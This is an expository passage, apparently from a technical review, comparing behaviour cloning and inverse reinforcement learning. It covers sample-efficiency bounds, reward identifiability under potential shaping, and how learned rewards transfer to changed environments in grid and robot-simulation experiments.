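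When the demonstrator is optimal, this leads to a loss on the order of ln |R|/m on new questions from the same distribution. The algorithm is not yet practical because a direct implementation has to store a weight for every reward, and the number of rewards grows exponentially with the number of parameters in a neural network. Joshi and colleagues leave open whether an approximation could compete with SFT for language models.

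This algorithm is sample-efficient partly because it doesn't have to find the right reward, but the usual argument that rewards transfer well assumes that the learner has found it. In the two-answer example, the algorithm always answers 0 without learning whether 1 is acceptable, which matters only when 0 is unavailable. In the original corridor, rolling right satisfies both candidate goals, so an algorithm of this kind can perform perfectly without identifying the correct one.

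### Is it worth estimating a reward?

Piot, Geist and Pietquin, in *Learning from Demonstrations*, compared behaviour cloning and IRL directly in 2013. They first proved that if a cloned policy has error rate ε in the states the expert usually visits, then

loss ≤ 2R_max ε / (1 − γ)²,

where R_max is the largest size of a reward and γ is the weight on later rewards, known as the discount. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) plays the part of the task's length, so this is another quadratic bound. With γ = 0.99, it corresponds to 100 steps.

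Piot and colleagues compared this bound with an existing one for SCIRL, an IRL algorithm that builds its reward from features. The SCIRL bound has a similar error term, another term for errors in estimating which features the expert's actions lead to, and a multiplier that can be well above 1. They concluded from this that estimating a reward only adds error. However, the two bounds are not directly comparable, because the SCIRL bound measures how far the expert falls short of the best policy under the learned reward, not how much the learner loses under the true reward.

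Their experiments had a different result. They generated 100 random decision problems, each with 50 to 100 states and 5 to 10 actions, and compared a cloned policy with SCIRL and a second IRL algorithm. They trained each algorithm on one expert recording of 50 to 500 steps, and both IRL algorithms could plan with full knowledge of the dynamics. When every state-action pair had its own random reward, behaviour cloning did better as the recordings grew longer. IRL did better when only a few pairs carried a reward, and its advantage was even larger when the reward depended only on the state.

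Piot and colleagues suggest that a mistake matters less when rewards are everywhere, because similar rewards will soon follow. Rewards like these also take a lot of data to estimate. If rewards are rare or depend on reaching particular states, one wrong action can keep the robot away from them for a long time. IRL has the advantage in this case because planning accounts for the later consequences of each action.

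They then changed the dynamics so that each action could still lead to the same states as before, but with different probabilities. They tried 50 such changes for each problem and used a perfect copy of the original expert's policy as a benchmark. With random rewards everywhere, the perfect copy lost little performance and behaviour cloning remained the better choice. With the other two kinds of reward, the IRL policies outperformed the perfect copy once they had enough data. A cloned policy could not have caught up, however many demonstrations it had from the original environment, because at best it would match the perfect copy.

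In these experiments, the approach that did better on the original problem also tended to do better after the change. This is limited evidence against a general trade-off between sample efficiency and transfer. Piot and colleagues compared the algorithms at equal amounts of data, not at equal performance on the original problem, so their results don't show which had higher effective robustness.

### Planning less far ahead

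IRL also has to assume how far ahead the expert looks. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that when demonstrations are limited, assuming a shorter horizon than the true one can produce a more expert-like policy. If γ₀ is the true discount and the learner uses a smaller γ, their bound on the loss is

2R_max/(1 − γ)² · √(ln(|S||Π_γ|/δ) / 2N) + R_max(γ₀ − γ) / ((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ)).

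Here N is the number of recorded state-action pairs and |Π_γ| is the number of policies that could be optimal with discount γ. The square-root term accounts for errors in the inferred reward, which shrink as N grows. The other term is the loss from short-sighted planning, which more data does not reduce.

Suppose γ₀ is 0.99 and R_max is 1. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 cuts the factor in front of the square root from 20,000 to 200, but raises the loss due to short-sightedness from 0 to 90. No policy can lose more than 100 points in this setting, so the bound is too loose to identify the best γ, but it does show why an intermediate γ might be best.

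Xu and colleagues also argue that a smaller γ shrinks the hypothesis class by leaving fewer policies to choose from. This seems to conflict with their definition, which counts any policy that is optimal for some reward that gives each state a single best action. A reward of 1 for a policy's own actions and 0 for all others makes that policy optimal at every γ. But the factor 1/(1 − γ)² favours a smaller γ even if the number of policies stays the same.

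They tested the idea with two IRL algorithms on four kinds of grid task, with a true discount of 0.99. They counted the states in which the learned policy chose a different action from the expert, including states missing from the demonstrations. The best discount was below 0.99 for every task and every amount of data. With the fewest demonstrations, the best discount was high, because planning further ahead let the algorithm extend what it had learned to nearby states. It fell sharply as data increased and later rose again.

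A designer can use the demonstrations to choose the discount. Xu and colleagues held back a fifth of the demonstrations, tried 20 discounts and kept the one that best predicted the held-back actions. This worked almost as well as choosing with access to the expert's action in every state.

A false assumption about the horizon therefore reduced the number of demonstrations needed and improved performance in the original environment. Xu and colleagues did not test the learned policies in changed environments, so we do not know whether the assumption would harm transfer. It might, because with a discount of 0.9, a reward 50 steps away counts for about 0.5% of its value, compared with 60% at 0.99. This may do no harm in a short corridor, but if a barrier forces a long detour, the robot might choose a smaller reward nearby. Testing on the held-back demonstrations would not reveal this problem.

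### What the guarantees hold fixed

Almost all of these guarantees assume that the robot will work in the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations. Compounding error takes the robot into unfamiliar states, but the dynamics and the goal remain the same. DAgger collects advice about these states, but not about what to do if someone later blocks the corridor. Joshi and colleagues allow new questions, but only from the same distribution as the training questions. A policy could meet the 5% guarantee after 2,100 demonstrations and still push against the barrier on every run once the corridor is blocked. The sample-size results for reward inference also don't guarantee that the inferred reward will still be right in a changed environment.

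Piot and colleagues' experiments with changed dynamics go beyond these assumptions and their own theory. They had no proof of why IRL did better with some kinds of reward than with others. Their changes were fairly mild, because every action could still lead to the same states as before and the true reward stayed where it was. A barrier that blocks some moves would be a larger change, and moving the red door would be a different kind of change.

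## When does an inferred reward carry over to a new environment?

A robot that plans with an inferred reward can find its way around a new barrier only if the reward describes the goal. Some rewards fit the demonstrations perfectly but describe the demonstrated route instead, and planning with one of these is no better than copying the route.

### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

IRL researchers usually exclude constant rewards, which fit any behaviour, by assuming that the expert is slightly random. In the standard model, the expert maximises the total reward plus a bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices over the available actions. The expert then takes action a in state s with a probability proportional to

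e^(Q(s, a)/λ),

where Q(s, a) is the value of taking that action and continuing optimally, and λ is the size of the bonus. Better actions are likelier, but every action has some chance. Under a constant reward, this expert would press every button equally often, so a clear preference for one button rules the constant reward out.

It does not rule out potential shaping, a way of changing rewards that Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999:

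R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here s′ is the next state, and the potential Φ can assign any number to each state. The robot receives a bonus when it enters a state and a penalty when it leaves. The bonus for entering a state cancels the penalty for leaving it one step later, because the discount γ applies equally to both. Over a whole run, only −Φ(s₀) is left, where s₀ is the starting state. This amount is the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies does not change. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that even unlimited demonstrations from a slightly random expert leave potential shaping undetermined.

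### A corridor with swapped buttons

A robot is in a corridor with three cells, and the goal is the one on the right. The robot has two buttons, "left" and "right". It gets a reward of 1 for entering the goal, which ends the run, and the discount is 0.9. The best policy is always to press "right", which is worth 1 from the middle cell and 0.9 from the left cell.

Suppose an IRL algorithm learns from this policy a reward equal to each action's advantage, which is how much worse the action is than the best one. Pressing "left" in the middle cell moves the robot to the left cell. This action is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is 0.19 less than going to the goal. Pressing "left" in the left cell leaves the robot against the wall and is also worth 0.81, which is 0.09 less than the best action there. The learned reward is the true one after potential shaping, with Φ equal to the value of each cell.

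| Cell | Button | Originally leads to | True reward | Learned reward | Leads to after the swap | True reward after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | "right" | Middle | 0 | 0 | Left (wall) | 0 |
| Left | "left" | Left (wall) | 0 | −0.09 | Middle | 0 |
| Middle | "right" | Goal | 1 | 0 | Left | 0 |
| Middle | "left" | Left | 0 | −0.19 | Goal | 1 |

In the original corridor, always pressing "right" earns 0 under the learned reward and any use of "left" earns less. The learned reward therefore explains the demonstrations perfectly.

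Suppose somebody now swaps the buttons. To reach the goal from the left cell, the robot must press "left" twice, which scores −0.09 + 0.9 × (−0.19) = −0.261 under the learned reward. Pressing "right" forever scores 0, so the robot stays against the left-hand wall, just as a cloned policy would. With the true reward, it would press "left" twice and score 0.9. More demonstrations from the original corridor would not help, because the learned reward already fits that corridor exactly.

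Shaping causes this failure only because the algorithm attached the scores to buttons. If it had attached them to moves between cells, going from the middle to the goal would score 0 and going back would score −0.19, whichever button the robot pressed. The bonuses and penalties would still cancel after the swap, and the robot would reach the goal.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a reward like the one in the table "entangled" with the dynamics. A simple version of their own algorithm converges to such a reward. To avoid this, they make the learned reward depend only on the current state. They prove that if the true reward also depends only on the state, demonstrations in a single environment can determine it up to a constant, and the learned reward then works under any dynamics.

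Their proof requires a chain of links between all the states, where two states are linked if the robot can reach both in one step from the same state. The corridor meets this condition because the robot can reach the left and middle cells from the left cell, and the left cell and the goal from the middle cell. For the shaped reward not to depend on the button, Φ must be equal for linked cells, and therefore the same everywhere.

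Fu and colleagues tested this on random problems with 16 states and four actions. The state-only version recovered the true reward and performed optimally under new dynamics. The version that could also use actions recovered a shaped reward and did only slightly better than random choice under the new dynamics. Restricting the reward to states is another assumption that improves both sample efficiency and transfer when it is true. It would be false for someone who cares how the robot opens a door as well as whether the door ends up open.

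### How small a change can be enough

Rewards can also depend on where an action leads, which creates another ambiguity. Only the average reward over the possible next states affects how good an action is, so a learner can raise the reward for one outcome and lower it for another without changing the predicted behaviour, as long as the average stays the same under the training dynamics.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this can make transfer arbitrarily bad. Suppose the new dynamics differ from the old, even slightly, for some action in some state. Then for any number we choose, there is a reward function that fits the original behaviour perfectly but gives that action an average reward equal to that number in the new environment. The proof reduces to two equations, which fix the old and new averages. They always have a solution because the two sets of probabilities differ and each adds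 up to 1.

Suppose a button takes the robot to the goal 90% of the time in training and 80% of the time in the new environment, and otherwise leaves it where it is. The true reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for staying put, so its average falls from 0.9 to 0.8. A learned reward of 2.8 for reaching the goal and −16.2 for staying put also averages 0.9 in training. In the new environment it averages −1, so the robot may avoid the button.

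The example works only with extreme rewards. If every reward were between -1 and 1, moving a tenth of the probability from one outcome to another could change the average reward by at most 0.2. Limiting the size of rewards therefore protects against small changes in the dynamics, but not against large ones. In the three-cell corridor, for example, pressing "right" in the middle cell never led back to the left cell before the swap, so any reward for that event fits the demonstrations.

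The theorem applies only if rewards can depend on the next state. If they depend only on the current state and action, reward cannot be redistributed across next states, but potential shaping may remain. Skalse and colleagues point out that all of it remains when each action has only one possible outcome, which is why the swapped buttons cause trouble even without the ambiguity from redistribution.

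### Watching the same goal in two environments

Demonstrations from a second environment can remove the ambiguity. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from an earlier result about a single slightly random expert. If we choose any value v(s) for each state, exactly one reward makes the expert's policy π optimal with those values:

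r(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a)v(s′).

The sum runs over the possible next states, and T gives their probabilities. The learner can freely choose one number for each state, so with |S| states the reward has |S| degrees of freedom.

An expert with the same reward in a different environment provides another formula of this kind. The two formulas must agree for every state and action, which gives linear equations in 2|S| unknown values. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is identifiable up to a constant, which never affects behaviour here, if and only if the matrix of these equations has rank 2|S| − 1. At that rank, the equations determine everything except the constant.

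The corridor with swapped buttons meets this condition if the robot earns a point for each step it spends in the goal cell, so that one reward covers both versions. There are six unknown values and the matrix has rank five, so one expert in each version would determine the reward up to a constant. A second expert in the original corridor would add nothing. Smaller differences between environments can also be enough. In a grid of 100 cells, Rolland and colleagues recovered the reward from two experts whose environments differed only in how often a move went to a random neighbouring cell, 20% of the time in one and 40% in the other. Two experts in the same environment can also be enough if they discount the future by different known amounts.

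No number of experts is enough to identify the reward fully if the state includes something that changes by itself, such as the weather, because the actions of people who can't affect the weather don't show which weather they prefer. But a robot may not need to know this preference to act optimally. Rolland and colleagues prove that rewards learned in two environments produce optimal behaviour in a third if and only if watching an expert there would not narrow down the reward any further.

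One experiment used a windy grid, where the wind pushed the agent one extra step. The true reward could not be recovered, but the reward learned from four experts, each with a different wind pattern, still produced the optimal policy under a new pattern. This result would change if the agent could control the wind, because its preferences about wind would then affect its actions.

Knowing which features a reward depends on can make it identifiable when it otherwise would not be. In a model of a firm deciding how much to invest, two experts were not enough to identify an unrestricted reward, because productivity varied outside the firm's control. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features (output, remaining capital and investment), the same two experts identified it exactly.

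### When only demonstrations are available

The rank condition assumes that the learner knows each expert's policy exactly. With a finite number of demonstrations, the learner can know each policy only approximately. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) show in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the rank condition is then too weak.

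Their counterexample has two states, and the expert wants to be in state 1. In one training environment, the expert's actions don't affect where it goes. In the other, one action in state 0 has a tiny effect. Since the expert can hardly influence where it goes, its behaviour is almost random in both environments. A reward with the opposite sign, which favours state 0, therefore explains the behaviour nearly as well. The rank condition holds however tiny the effect is. In a new environment where actions do matter, a robot with the reversed reward tries to leave the state the expert wanted to be in.

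Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure how different the two environments are. Each environment has its own set of undetectable reward changes, which form a subspace, a higher-dimensional version of a line or plane. Principal angles describe how far two subspaces point in different directions. The smallest is always zero, because adding a constant is undetectable in every environment. The next smallest, θ₂, is above zero exactly when the rank condition holds. If each expert falls short of optimal by at most ε̂ under the learned reward, then the loss under any new dynamics is at most

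ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ₂/2)),

where η and σ are constants that depend on the problem.

The angle has a large effect on this bound. At 90°, sin²(θ₂/2) is 0.5, while at 10° it is about 0.0076, so ε̂ has to be 66 times smaller to give the same guarantee. In Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's analysis, the number of demonstrations grows with 1/ε̂², so a pair of environments at 10° needs about 4,300 times as many demonstrations as a pair at 90°. These are worst-case figures, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour do not know whether the bounds are tight. But if they are even roughly right, choosing better environments could help more than any realistic increase in the number of demonstrations.

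They also give a guarantee for a single expert, but it covers only environments similar to the original. Part of the possible loss depends on the largest principal angle between the old and new environments, and more demonstrations do not reduce that part.

Their experiments used a six-by-six grid, with a north wind for one expert and an east wind for the other. They varied the wind's strength and gave the learner between 1,000 and a million demonstrations from each expert. A stronger wind increased the angle between the environments, and the learned reward transferred better. One test environment was much like the corridor with swapped buttons. Each action was rotated a quarter turn clockwise, so "right" moved the agent down and "down" moved it left.

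### Choosing where to ask for demonstrations

Changing an object's mass or friction often costs a laboratory less than paying a skilled operator for another demonstration. Villin and colleagues therefore let the learner choose the environment for each demonstration from a fixed set. The environments share one reward, a weighted sum of known features, and differ only in their dynamics. The learner is given the dynamics and has to infer the reward weights.

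To decide which dynamics are informative, the method asks how much the best policy would change if the weights changed slightly in a given direction. The measure is the curvature

H_P(θ) = ∇²V*_P(θ),

where θ is the list of weights, V*_P is the best value that any policy can achieve under dynamics P, and ∇² denotes the matrix of second derivatives. If the curvature in a direction is high, a few demonstrations are enough to estimate the weights in that direction. If it is zero, no number of demonstrations under P will ever be enough. Potential shaping has zero curvature, and so does any change to the reward in states that the robot cannot reach. The directions with curvature above zero make up the identifiable subspace of P.

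The method works as follows:

1. In a warm-up phase, the learner cycles through all the available dynamics until its estimate of the weights is reliable enough to guide its choices.
2. In the active phase, it calculates how much each set of dynamics would add to what it knows, giving most credit for directions about which it has learned little.
3. It asks the expert for demonstrations under the dynamics with the largest gain, updates its estimate and chooses again.

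If the warm-up takes up no more than half of the n rounds, and the expert does not give too many demonstrations in each, the loss under the worst of the available dynamics is at most on the order of

d⋆d_U / (nm),

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here m is the number of demonstrations per round, d_U is the number of directions that at least one demonstration environment, or several together, can identify, and d⋆ measures how noisy the demonstrations are compared with the information they carry. This error is of order 1/n, so halving it takes twice as many demonstrations, compared with four times as many in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's earlier analysis.

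The number of available sets of dynamics affects only the length of the warm-up. If the learner cycled through them throughout, and only one set was informative, the number of sets would replace d_U in the guarantee. With 100 sets of dynamics and ten identifiable directions, active selection would improve the bound by a factor of ten.

For dynamics outside the available set, the bound has an extra term,

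g⊥(P)B²,

where B is the largest size that the weights can have. The quantity g⊥(P) measures how strongly the best policy under P depends on directions that none of the available dynamics can identify. This part of the error is a bias, and further demonstrations from the same set will not remove it. If every demonstration comes from the original three-cell corridor, the learner has this bias when somebody swaps the buttons. Adding the swapped version to the set removes it.

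The two candidate goals in the red-door corridor also differ only in a direction with zero curvature, because nobody in the recordings could reach a state where the door was elsewhere.

### How much the choice of environment helped

Villin and colleagues first tested the method on random problems with 20 states and five actions. Each learner received 100 demonstrations, and methods that used several environments could draw on ten sets of dynamics. In the "uniformly diverse" groups of dynamics, rewards transferred about equally poorly between all pairs. In the "arbitrarily diverse" groups, some dynamics were similar and others were isolated. The researchers then measured the worst loss over 1,000 new sets of dynamics.

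The experiments compared active selection with several alternatives. Environment design, an earlier method, looks for environments where the current reward estimate is likely to do badly. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a policy until a classifier cannot distinguish its behaviour from the expert's. RIME learns a single policy by imitating experts under several dynamics. The table gives the loss (lower is better), averaged over 20 runs and multiplied by 100.

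| Method | Source of demonstrations | Loss after uniformly diverse training | Loss after arbitrarily diverse training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active selection, no warm-up | Chosen dynamics | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active selection after warm-up | Chosen dynamics | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design | Chosen dynamics | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| IRL, cycling through dynamics | All ten | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL | One | 18.18 | 24.36 |
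| GAIL | One | 26.62 | 96.06 |
| Behaviour cloning | One | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| RIME | Several | 4.91 | 24.47 |

When all the demonstrations came from one environment, IRL transferred worse than behaviour cloning, so inferring a reward was no advantage in itself. In the uniformly diverse sets, spreading the same number of demonstrations over several environments reduced IRL's loss by more than four-fifths. RIME also did far better on these sets than IRL with a single environment, although it learned a policy and no reward. In the arbitrarily diverse sets, cycling through the dynamics was barely better than cloning from one environment, and active selection gave a clearer improvement.

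GAIL may have done poorly because Villin and colleagues trained a new policy on its learned reward for each test environment. Fu and colleagues point out that once GAIL has copied the expert perfectly, its classifier gives every state and action the same score, so the learned reward is constant.

The results also suggest that the angle between environments does not fully predict transfer. The average second principal angle was about 33° in the arbitrarily diverse sets and only about 2° in the uniformly diverse ones, yet losses on unseen dynamics were much larger after training on the arbitrarily diverse sets. This may be because the search that created those sets worked partly by redirecting moves to the starting state, which can make other states harder to reach and so harder to learn about.

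The second test used 100 mazes on a seven-by-seven grid, with three goals of different value. Without a warm-up, active selection needed 20 demonstrations to do as well across the mazes as cycling did with 100. The paper's claim that the method needs up to five times fewer demonstrations comes from this result. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60 demonstrations.

The guarantee requires the warm-up, so it does not cover the version that achieved the fivefold saving. In the arbitrarily diverse problems, the loss under the training dynamics rose steadily with the share of demonstrations used for the warm-up. Using one third of them raised the loss by about 15%, and cycling throughout roughly tripled it. The tenfold example above probably does not explain the savings either. Each state-action pair in the experiments had its own weight, with 100 in the random problems and 245 in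 the mazes, so there were probably more identifiable directions than available dynamics.

The active learner often chose mazes in which walls blocked off every goal. An expert that cannot reach a goal moves at random, which shows that it has no preference among the cells it can reach. Demonstrations of successful behaviour alone would have shown this less directly.

These results suggest that when demonstrations are scarce, it helps to collect some of them in different situations to learn values. They are also evidence against a general trade-off between sample efficiency and out-of-distribution reliability, since active selection used demonstrations more efficiently in training and also transferred best to unseen dynamics. But the methods were compared at equal numbers of demonstrations, as in the experiments by Piot and colleagues, so the results do not show which method had higher effective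 robustness.

### What the learner has to know already

Villin and colleagues used small simulated environments in which the learner knew all the relevant features. Giving each state and action its own weight ensures that the hypothesis class includes the true reward, but this is impossible when there are too many states to list, so a designer has to choose the features.

The simulated expert also behaved as the learner's model assumed, with the same degree of randomness. Villin and colleagues extend their guarantee to experts who are slightly wrong about the goal, or more or less random than the learner assumes. The bound then includes an extra term, proportional to the expert's own loss, that more demonstrations cannot reduce. When the assumed randomness is wrong, that loss grows with the square of the relative error, so a 20% error can cause four times as much loss as a 10% error.

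Even this extension requires that a single reward, close to the true one, explain the expert's behaviour in every demonstration environment. But a person may plan carefully in a familiar corridor and follow the crowd in an unfamiliar one, so the demonstrations would differ for reasons unrelated to the goal.

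## What do transfer experiments with robots and simulated agents show?

A robot arm has too many states to list, unlike the small grids in Villin and colleagues' experiments. The learner therefore has to represent its policy or reward with a neural network, and it usually learns what its actions do by trying them. The best-known comparisons of copied policies with learned rewards under these conditions date from 2017 to 2023 and used small networks in simulators. They are outdated as a guide to what robots can do, but they still help explain why each approach fails.

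### A moved wall and an injured ant

Fu and colleagues tested whether rewards that depend only on the state would survive a change of dynamics in such tasks. Their algorithm, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), trains a policy alongside a classifier, which estimates the probability that a step came from the expert:

D(s, a, s′) = e^f / (e^f + π(a|s)), where f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

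Here π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy would take the action, g is the reward the designer wants, and the other two terms have the form of potential shaping. In each round, the algorithm runs the policy, trains the classifier to distinguish the policy's steps from the expert's, and then trains the policy on the reward log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π(a|s). Any shaping the algorithm learns can go into h, so after training the designer discards h and keeps g as a cleaner description of the goal.

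In the first test, an agent had to go round the left side of a wall to reach a target. The wall then moved, so the only way round was on the right. Only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently reached the target. A policy trained with GAIL, the classifier-based imitation method, followed the old route and got stuck.

The second test used a simulated four-legged "ant" that had learned to run forwards. Fu and colleagues shrank and disabled its two front legs. A new policy trained on AIRL's reward made the ant turn to face forwards and crawl on its back legs, scoring 130, while a policy trained on the true reward scored 316. The GAIL policy had been nearly optimal on the healthy ant, but it scored −59 on the disabled one and did not move it forwards.

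This comparison favours the learned reward, because AIRL trained a new policy in each changed environment, while the GAIL policy had no training there. It still shows that a good reward is useful in practice, because it allows further training without further demonstrations.

The state-only assumption helped rewards transfer but lowered scores on ordinary benchmark tasks, where the environment did not change. With 50 demonstrations, GAIL and an unrestricted version of AIRL did about equally well on these tasks. Restricting AIRL's reward to states lowered its score with the same demonstrations from 1,239 to 1,089 on the ant, and from 1,840 to 892 on a running "half-cheetah", where the expert scored 1,811. This pattern is consistent with a trade-off between transfer and efficient use of demonstrations, although Fu and colleagues did not test the half-cheetah in a changed environment.

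Other researchers had trouble reproducing AIRL's success. *f-IRL* (2020), which introduced a rival algorithm, repeated the injured-ant test with 16 demonstrations and could not match the published AIRL score. In *OPIRL* (2021), Hoshino, Ota and colleagues found that AIRL's reward scored −44 in a similar maze, worse than the policies learned by two imitation methods, DAC (−32) and OPOLO (−36). AIRL's reward scored −9 on an ant with two shortened legs.

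Their own algorithm, OPIRL, keeps AIRL's classifier but learns from a record of past attempts as well as the current policy's latest ones. Agents trained on its learned reward scored −14 in the maze, close to the −8 with the true reward, and 622 on the ant with shortened legs, compared with 730 with the true reward. When they doubled the length of all the ant's legs instead, OPIRL averaged 2,024, compared with 5,419 with the true reward, and its results varied widely between runs.

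Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, attribute AIRL's failures to the reinforcement learning it uses internally. They argue that demonstrations in a single large environment will usually determine a state-only reward up to a constant, so the obstacle must be noisy training. They propose learning the reward using only fresh attempts by the current policy, which is more stable, and then reusing old attempts when training the new policy, which is faster. However, their analysis treats unknown dynamics as randomly drawn, and the dynamics of a real maze are far from random.

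### Practice in place of demonstrations

Hoshino and colleagues call OPIRL sample-efficient because it needs fewer attempts in the environment, whereas the trade-off discussed here concerns the number of demonstrations. They also varied that number, but only in an unchanged environment. With one demonstration on the ordinary ant, behaviour cloning scored −1,133, OPIRL 4,341 and DAC 4,742, compared with 4,875 for the expert. With 16 demonstrations, cloning reached 4,339.

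OPIRL and DAC both run the policy in the environment and compare its behaviour with the expert's demonstrations. Behaviour cloning only trains the policy to take the expert's actions in the expert's states, so its objective doesn't account for a small mistake leading the robot into an alcove off the corridor. If the robot enters the alcove while a method is running the policy, the method will lower the reward for being there, because the expert never went there. The policy then learns to avoid the alcove or to come out of it, although no demonstration covered either.

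Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu argued in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) that these methods outperform cloning mostly because they match the states the expert visits as well as the expert's actions. Through practice, the agent learns about the dynamics, which it would otherwise need more demonstrations to learn. Rajaraman and colleagues' algorithm for known dynamics uses the same information.

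Matching the states an expert visited does not help when the environment changes, because those states come from the old environment. If the expert always went around the left side of a wall, a policy that matches those states will keep heading left after that side is blocked.

DAC learned the ant's gait from one demonstration about as well as OPIRL, but it recovers no reusable reward, and its policy scored −39 on the ant with shortened legs. Two methods can therefore need equally few demonstrations but transfer very differently. Here too, however, only OPIRL trained a new policy on the changed ant.

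### Policies that follow the wrong cue

A cloned policy can also fail because it has learned to respond to the wrong thing. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In recordings of a good driver, the light predicts braking well, because someone who is braking now was usually braking a moment ago. A cloned policy may learn to brake when the light is on and ignore pedestrians. It predicts the recorded actions accurately, but when it drives, it never starts to brake, because the light comes on only after braking has begun. Seeing the dashboard gives the policy more information but makes it drive worse.

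More recordings of the same kind would not help, since the light is just as predictive in all of them. Letting the policy drive would help, because the car soon ends up in situations that the expert avoided. State matching can therefore correct a confusion that shows up when the policy acts, but not reliance on a cue that works perfectly throughout training, such as the position of the red door in the corridor.

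*The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (Toyer, Shah and colleagues, 2020) uses eight tasks to test which cues a policy relies on. For example, a small robot with a gripper has to push blocks into a corner, arrange them in a line or sort them by colour. People demonstrate each task from one fixed starting arrangement, and the tests then change one aspect at a time. Toyer and colleagues chose the arrangements so that a person could work out the goal from a handful of demonstrations.

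Each learner had ten demonstrations per task. The table shows average scores across the tasks, where 1 matches a perfect demonstrator and 0 matches a robot that does nothing. The multi-task versions share most of their network across all eight tasks.

| Method | Original arrangement | Slightly moved objects | New layout | New colours | New shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
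| GAIL | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Multi-task cloning | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Multi-task GAIL | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

GAIL learned more than behavioural cloning from the same ten demonstrations. It also performed better when the objects moved or changed shape, but worse when they changed colour. Whether the more sample-efficient method transfers worse therefore depends on what changes. On one task, policies made much the same forward arc wherever the robot started. On others, they froze or moved the wrong way when a block had an unfamiliar colour.

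Toyer and colleagues trained GAIL on a simpler task, in which the robot has to drive into a coloured region and stay there. They used the same demonstrations with two camera views, one centred on the robot and one fixed on the workspace. Both versions scored 1.00 in the original arrangement, but the view determined which change the policy could handle. With a new layout, the robot-centred version scored 0.71 and the fixed version 0.08. With a new colour, the robot-centred version scored 0.40 and the fixed version 0.95. The robot-centred policies tended to turn until the region was straight ahead and then drive, which works wherever the region is.

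Training on images shifted by a few pixels or rotated by a few degrees raised behavioral cloning's score from 0.55 to 0.64 in the original arrangement and from 0.41 to 0.56 when the objects had moved slightly. This training builds in the correct assumption that small movements don't change the task. It barely helped with new layouts, which require different actions.

MAGICAL provides little evidence about learned rewards. Toyer and colleagues tested GAIL's policies without retraining them, and an older method that infers a reward from features worked too poorly on most tasks to be worth comparing.

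### Rewards that only recognise the demonstrations

Learned rewards can also fit the demonstrations too closely. Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *BC-IRL* that the usual maximum-entropy approach to IRL encourages this, because it raises the reward along the expert's path and lowers it wherever else the policy goes. In one of their tasks, four demonstrations start from the four corners of a square and meet at a goal in the centre. AIRL learned a reward shaped like an X, high along the four paths and uniformly low everywhere else, so an agent that starts between the arms gets no indication of which way to go.

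Their alternative judges a reward by the policy it produces:

1. The algorithm updates the policy by reinforcement learning on the current reward.
2. It measures how far the updated policy's actions differ from the expert's in the recorded states, which is the behaviour cloning loss.
3. It works backwards through the policy update to find how a different reward would have reduced that loss, and adjusts the reward accordingly.

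Because the policy explores as it learns, the reward has to guide it from many states outside the demonstrations. BC-IRL learned a bowl-shaped reward that improved steadily towards the centre. From new starting points, policies trained on this reward ended at an average squared distance of 0.04 from the goal, compared with 0.53 for AIRL.

The X-shaped reward did point to the right goal, however. When Szot and colleagues gave AIRL three times as much training in the new setting, it reached 0.08. Much of the failure in this task came from a lack of guidance, which more training could overcome. If the reward had pointed to the wrong goal, more training would have made the results worse.

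In a second task, a simulated robot arm with seven joints had to move its hand to within 10 centimetres of a target. Szot and colleagues provided 100 demonstrations with targets in a cube 20 centimetres wide, then tested on targets in larger cubes. Only about 5% of the largest cube's volume lies inside the original one. The table shows success rates.

| What transferred | 25 cm cube | 40 cm cube | 55 cm cube |
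|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL reward | 100% | 100% | 76% |
| AIRL reward | 96% | 94% | 34% |
| BC-IRL policy | 94% | 70% | 48% |
| AIRL policy | 89% | 57% | 38% |
| Behaviour cloning policy | 86% | 56% | 35% |
| GAIL policy | 88% | 58% | 37% |

Szot and colleagues used the reward learned by each algorithm to train a new policy in the larger cube, and compared it with the same algorithm's original policy, copied over without further training. With BC-IRL, training a new policy raised success in the largest cube from 48% to 76%. With AIRL, it brought no improvement, so further training helps only if the reward gives useful guidance in the new places.

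In the 40-centimetre cube, even AIRL's reward did far better than the cloned policy. Inferring a reward therefore had a large advantage over cloning under a moderate shift but none under a bigger one, unless the algorithm was designed to extrapolate. BC-IRL's advantage also nearly disappeared when an obstacle blocked the way to the centre in the first task. Its average squared distance was 0.79, with large variation between runs, compared with 0.83 for exact maximum-entropy IRL.

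### Rewards that cannot train a new policy

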